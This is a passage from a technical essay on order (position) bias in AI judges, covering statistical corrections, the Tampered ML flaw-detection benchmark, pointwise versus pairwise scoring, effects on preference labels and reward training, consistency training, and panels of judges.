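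The other remedy is to write each answer in a short and an elaborate version with the same content, and have the judge compare the two. Quality then cancels, as it does when two answers trade places. Suppose the judge prefers the elaborate version 85% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.41. Their average, 1.07, is the effect of the elaborate wording, and half their difference, 0.66, is the order term.

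Xu and colleagues used such pairs with four open-weight judges. They measured the evidence about *c* in nats, where each nat means the data fit one value *e* times better than another. Across the range of values they tested, eight pairs of versions gave 10.8 nats and forty gave 172.7. The same verdicts gave none if the model treated the two versions as unrelated answers.

This works only if the versions are equally good, which is easy to arrange by adding only empty phrases. With real answers, a longer version may explain something that the shorter one leaves unclear, and the model's estimate of bias would then include the effect of a useful explanation. Reversing the order of two answers avoids this problem because it leaves their text unchanged.

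### Does one order term fit every pair?

The correction assumes that a judge's order term is the same for every pair. *DIAL* tested this by giving simulated judges a different order term for each pair but fitting only one per judge. The variation ranged from none to a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with the judges' average order terms of 0.3 to 1.2. At the highest variation, Kendall's tau fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring order and better than the 0.89 from human comparisons alone.

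The variation in that test was random and averaged zero for each judge, so many of the errors cancelled. They wouldn't cancel if the order term depended on something one system does more often than others. Zhao, Wang and Chen found such a case. Order affected two judges' verdicts when one answer displayed citations, but not when the answers were identical and had none.

Suppose a judge's order term is 1.8 when one answer has citations and 0.2 otherwise, and the evaluator subtracts the average, 1.0, from every comparison. If a pair with citations appears in both orders, the remaining 0.8 favors each answer once and cancels. If the pair appears in only one order, the first answer keeps the 0.8 lead and appears to have a 69% chance of winning even when the two are equally good. Using loops instead of swaps therefore makes the result depend more on the assumption that the order term is the same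 for every comparison.

An evaluator can check for this by swapping the order within a sample of pairs and estimating the order term separately for different groups, such as pairs with and without citations, or coding and writing tasks. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the statistical model needs more than one order term. The evaluator should also re-estimate the order term for each new task, since Claude Haiku 4.5's differed so much between factual answers and news summaries.

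It is harder to deal with two answers in the same pair that gain different amounts from being first. As the previous section showed, verdicts on one pair can't reveal the two gains separately. A third answer can, if each answer's gain is the same against every opponent. For any pair, the log-odds that A wins when first, minus the log-odds that A wins when second, equals the sum of the two answers' gains. If the sums are 2.0 for A and B, 2.0 for A and C, and 1.0 for B and C, then:

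A's gain = (2.0 + 2.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

B and C each gain 0.5 from going first. In the earlier example, the log-odds that A beat B were 1.2 with A first and −0.8 with A second. Subtracting A's gain of 1.5 from the first figure gives −0.3, so B appears better.

That conclusion treats second place as neutral and first place as a bonus. One could equally treat first place as neutral and second place as a penalty. A would then lead by 0.7, because it loses more than B does by going second. Both choices give the same lead if every answer gains the same amount from going first, but if the gains differ, the winner can depend on the choice. The verdicts can't show which choice is right, because the judge never sees an answer without a position. The evaluator has to find out which answer is better in some other way, such as by checking both against a known solution.

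## When AI judges supervise other models

Developers use AI judges to pick answers for users, label training data and choose which experiments an AI research agent should run. One argument for trusting these verdicts after correcting for order is that a valid comparison depends only on the content of the answers, and showing both orders equally often removes any dependence on order, so balanced judging is valid.

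The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its verdicts depend only on content, but the longer answer isn't always better. The second premise also holds only for averages, not for single verdicts.

Whether balanced judging is good enough depends on what the comparison has to deliver.

| What the comparison must deliver | What balancing the orders does | What can still go wrong |
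|---|---|---|
| A fair ranking over many items | Stops position from favouring one system, if both gain equally from going first | The judge may prefer something other than quality |
| The right size of lead | Keeps the leader but shrinks the lead | The evaluator may report the shrunken lead as the real one |
| The right verdict on one item | Exposes some unreliable verdicts, if the judge sees both orders | The judge may be wrong in both orders |

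A leaderboard mainly needs a fair ranking. A company deciding whether a new model is worth its higher price needs to know how much better it is. Safety reviews, answers sent to users and training labels all need correct individual verdicts, which are the hardest to get. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed when researchers reran a judge without changing anything. They had chosen two closely matched models, so most comparisons would be more stable. They suggest, but did not test, that the contested cases in a safety review may be the most likely to change.

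### Finding one planted flaw

*Tampered ML*, released in October 2026, tests individual verdicts on whether an experiment can support its conclusion, a task that matters for AI safety. The judge must say which of two experimental designs is sounder. One describes a published experiment, and the other is a copy with one planted flaw, such as a method that gets more tuning than the methods it is compared with or test data that leaks into training. The 1,858 pairs come from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changes only 2% of the text.

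Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of pairs and was right in both orders on 79.6% of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a per-order accuracy of about 66% but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, even though it had written the flaws when the researchers built the test.

These figures describe difficult cases, because the researchers removed pairs that several models had solved easily. Some labels are also doubtful. Reviewers with graduate training in the field checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from those verdicts that 86% of the full set is valid. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the design had changed but did not think it had clearly become worse, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible choices.

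Opus 4.6 is accurate enough as a judge for some purposes but not others. Suppose one research team produced the sound designs and another produced the flawed copies. With random order, the judge would prefer the sound team's designs about 66% of the time, which is easily enough to rank the teams correctly over thousands of verdicts. But a developer who relied on a single verdict to decide which experiment to run would choose the flawed design about a third of the time.

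Asking in both orders helps, but leaves many pairs undecided. Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43% of pairs and wrong in both on 10%. On the other 47%, its two verdicts disagreed. A developer could trust two matching verdicts more than a single one, but they were still correct only about 81% of the time.

A judge can look decent or poor depending on whether it is tested in one order or both. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls testing in both orders standard practice, but not every benchmark is used that way. For *J1*, a Meta project that trains judges, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed earlier work and used one random order on three benchmarks and both orders on two others. On PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs with known correct answers, their smaller judge scored 59.2% when tested in one order and 39.1% when tested in both.

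### Seeing the flaw and choosing it anyway

When a model in *Tampered ML* was right in only one order, the sound design had usually come first. A model that simply prefers the first design would produce the same pattern, so these successes could have been luck. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind 8,781 one-order successes by 19 models. In 85.5% of cases (92.0% for Opus 4.6), the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. In nearly all the others, it criticised the altered part of the design for a different reason.

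So the models can often find the flaw, but this doesn't prove that the flaw decided the verdict. Because the designs differ in so little text, a model already leaning towards the first one would probably look for arguments in the altered part. The audit also covered only the order in which the model was right. In one published example, a model that saw the sound design first called the other design's exclusion of failed cases a red flag. When the sound design came second, the model praised the same exclusion, so position may determine which side a model argues for when it can argue for either.

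Other mistakes are unrelated to order. Some models treated extra detail as rigour, or common practice as evidence that a method was sound. One preferred a flawed design because it disclosed that information had leaked into the experiment. If a model makes the same mistake in both orders, swapping the designs will only make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

The models were more accurate across 896 of the harder pairs when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and naming the type of flaw helped more. The researchers had selected these pairs because at least one of three leading models had failed on them, so rerunning the models might have corrected some errors anyway. But a rerun wouldn't easily explain the further gain from naming the type of flaw. Giving the models separate critiques of each design also helped, without revealing that a flaw had been planted. This is more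 useful in practice, because a real reviewer doesn't know that exactly one of two proposals is flawed.

On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model with an adjustable reasoning setting also became more accurate as it wrote more reasoning, though the gains shrank at the higher settings. But a better model helped more than extra reasoning, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

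### Scoring one answer at a time

Pointwise scoring removes the order of the answers. In *Tampered ML*, models scored each design separately three times, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as correct if the sound design had the higher average, and counted ties as half. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than in single pairwise presentations. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, perhaps because it had the most to gain from removing order effects.

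Whitehouse and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same data, and the pointwise judges were right more often when a pairwise judge had to be right in both orders to get credit. But that test is stricter for the pairwise judge, which gets no credit for being right in only one order. The next table gives half credit for these cases and for tied scores. The first two columns of percentages are their results on PPE Correctness, and the other two are calculated from those.

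| Judge | Right | Changed verdict or tied scores | Wrong | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, pairwise in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| Smaller, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| Larger, pairwise in both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
| Larger, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |

The pointwise advantage disappears when unsettled pairs receive half credit. The smaller pointwise judge settled many more pairs than the pairwise one, but about half of the additional decisions were wrong. On JudgeBench, a test with 350 pairs, the pointwise judge scored about three points higher at the smaller size and two points lower at the larger one.

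How much accuracy pointwise scoring loses therefore varies. *Tampered ML* is probably an unusually hard test for it, because two designs that differ by one choice are much easier to compare side by side than to score separately. But an AI agent's proposal rarely comes with a nearly identical rival. When it doesn't, pairwise accuracy overstates how well a judge would do, and the lower pointwise accuracy is more realistic.

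Pairwise and pointwise scoring can also produce different winners. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to give matching verdicts in both formats. It did so only 65.5% of the time on their benchmark, compared with 60.6% for the model they started from. An evaluator who switches to pointwise scoring to avoid order effects may therefore get a different winner for reasons unrelated to order.

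### When verdicts become training data

A preference label records which of two answers a judge preferred. Developers use many such labels to train a model to produce the preferred kind of answer, or to train a reward model that scores answers during later training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of AI-generated labels, which are much cheaper than human ones.

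The harm from an order effect depends on whether position is related to anything else. If both answers come from the same model and the developer lists them in the order they were generated, a fixed order mostly adds random errors. It is far more dangerous when position depends on which model wrote the answer. For example, if the old model's answer always comes first, a judge that favors the first answer will favor the old model.

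Suppose the new model would win 73% of comparisons if order had no effect, and the judge has an order term of 1.42, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 does on factual answers. The table shows how the judge would label 1,000 pairs on average.

| How the judge sees the pairs | Labels favouring the new model | Labels favouring the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model always first | 397 | 603 |
| New model always first | 918 | 82 |
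| Random order | 657 | 343 |
| Both orders, keeping only matching verdicts | 364 | 49 |

If the old model's answer always comes first, most of the labels favour the worse model. Training on them would reward whatever distinguishes the old model's answers, such as their tone or layout, and collecting more labels in the same way would reinforce the mistake. With random order, most labels favour the better model, although many are still wrong. Keeping only the pairs where the judge picks the same answer in both orders gives the most accurate labels but discards 587 of the 1,000 pairs. In real data, the discarded pairs would mostly be close comparisons, which may be the ones a good model still needs to learn from.

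A judge that strongly favours the second answer, as DeepSeek-chat does, creates the opposite problem. If a developer used it to compare each new version of a model with the previous one and always showed the new version second, every version would seem to be a large improvement even if nothing had changed.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to write and answer peer reviews, left LLM judges out of its training reward because their verdicts changed when the order was swapped or the judge was run again. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, kept the judge but showed it every pair in both orders and counted changed verdicts as ties.

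Order also matters when developers train the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues compared training on each pair in one random order with training on both orders. They built each pair with a known better answer, so order could not have corrupted the labels. On PPE Correctness, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 36.7% of pairs after training in one order and on 36.8% after training in both. On JudgeBench, training in both orders reduced the share from 32.9% to 27.7%. Training on both orders therefore doesn't reliably teach a judge to ignore order.

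### Rewarding judges for consistent verdicts

Researchers have tried a more direct approach, using reinforcement learning to reward judges for consistency. The model produces several responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues gave a reward only when the judge was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share that were right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But per-order accuracy stayed at about 58%, and more than a third of the verdicts that became consistent were wrong in both orders.

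In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) changed training to average rewards across both answer orders instead of separately for each. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and gives 16 verdicts in each order. All 16 earn the reward when the better answer comes first, and none do when it comes second. If training averages each order separately, every reward equals its average, so the judge learns nothing. If it averages all 32 together, the wrong verdicts fall below the average and become less likely.

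Xu and colleagues used both averages because the combined average alone produced almost no improvement. The next table compares their method with simpler ones on JudgeBench. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them, since the judge gets each pair right twice, once or never.

| Training | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Per-order accuracy |
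|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting judge | 68.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| Each pair in one order, balanced overall | 73.4% | 52.0% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| Both orders as separate examples | 77.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% | 62.9% |
| Both orders linked | 81.1% | 56.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

Linking the orders raised both-orders accuracy by 7.7 points but per-order accuracy by only 1.6, so most of the improvement came from steadier verdicts rather than better recognition of the right answer. With both orders as separate examples, the judge became more consistent mainly by being wrong in both orders more often. Linking the orders had a similar effect on the researchers' own benchmark of 1,483 pairs, raising both-orders accuracy from 37.7% to 45.0% and per-order accuracy from 53.4% to 54.8%.

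A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is a useful warning, because an evaluator can send that pair to a person. Before training, the judge's verdict changed on 31% of JudgeBench pairs. After linked training, it changed on only 19%, but about 70% of the consistent verdicts were correct both before and after. The evaluator would therefore get fewer warnings and miss more errors.

Consistency training doesn't always have this effect. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined a shared average with an extra reward for matching verdicts and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a small Llama model on MT-Bench, consistency rose by 7.4 points and both-orders accuracy by 6.3, so most of the additional consistent verdicts were correct. On RewardBench, consistency rose by 5.8 points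 but both-orders accuracy by only 0.8. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports consistency gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points from a related method. A gain in consistency is hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy figure.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes training a model without correct answers. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each of a series of moral dilemmas from classic novels. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and its verdicts became the reward for its own training. After training, reversing the options in other, ambiguous moral scenarios changed the model's choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

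The model's answers became steadier without improving. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It took the side of the person telling a story about as often as before, even when the researchers retold the story from the other person's side. When judging arguments, it became more sensitive to order, changing its verdict on 38.5% of pairs instead of about 30%. Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt made it even steadier on the ambiguous scenarios, with only 2.1% of choices changing. Arbitrary examples also lowered the rate, to 4.3%. Consistency can therefore be easy to produce and weak evidence of good judgment.

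### Can a panel of judges cancel the bias?

A large electorate cancels only random differences between voters. When most of the voters who are affected by ballot order lean towards the first name, adding more voters makes the result more precise but not fairer. The same limit applies to AI judges, which some evaluators combine in the hope that their biases will cancel.

Combining votes seems more promising with AI judges because some favour the first answer and others the second. If all fifteen judges from the experiment on factual answers voted on two equally good answers, the first would receive about 56% of their votes. That is much closer to even than most of the judges would be alone.

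However, an evaluator would probably choose the strongest judges rather than all fifteen, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all favoured the first position. If their verdicts on equally good answers were independent, a majority vote among the three would amplify this shared preference, choosing the first answer 87% of the time, compared with 72% to 81% for each judge alone.

Randomizing the order separately for each judge fixes this without requiring more verdicts. Each judge then has a 50% chance of choosing each of two equally good answers, and so does the majority. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) goes further by giving each of five judges every item in both orders and with three versions of the instructions. With the resulting 30 verdicts per item, researchers can distinguish disagreement between judges from a single judge's sensitivity to order or wording.

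Errors that judges share for other reasons are harder to fix. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in both orders on an average of 69% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on at most 53 of the 1,858 pairs, but they did so on 290. Bad labels explain some of these shared failures. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the pairs they checked from the 290, which suggests that about 190 are valid. At least two of the three models were right in both orders on 72% of pairs, only about three points better than the average for one model.

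Agreement between judges can therefore mislead in the same way as agreement between orders. *Pinned and Still Unstable* tested 15 expected rankings of one model above another, and only eight held under every judge. In three of the others, the judges disagreed, and in two, a judge's own verdicts varied too much between runs. In the last two, all the judges agreed on the opposite ranking. The study doesn't report which ranking was correct, and the judges' agreement doesn't show which was.

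To find errors that all the judges share, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the human comparisons that *DIAL* uses. Human opinion may not be enough for research proposals either. *Tampered ML* notes that some disagreements about experimental design can't be resolved on paper, and that settling them may require running both experiments and comparing the results.
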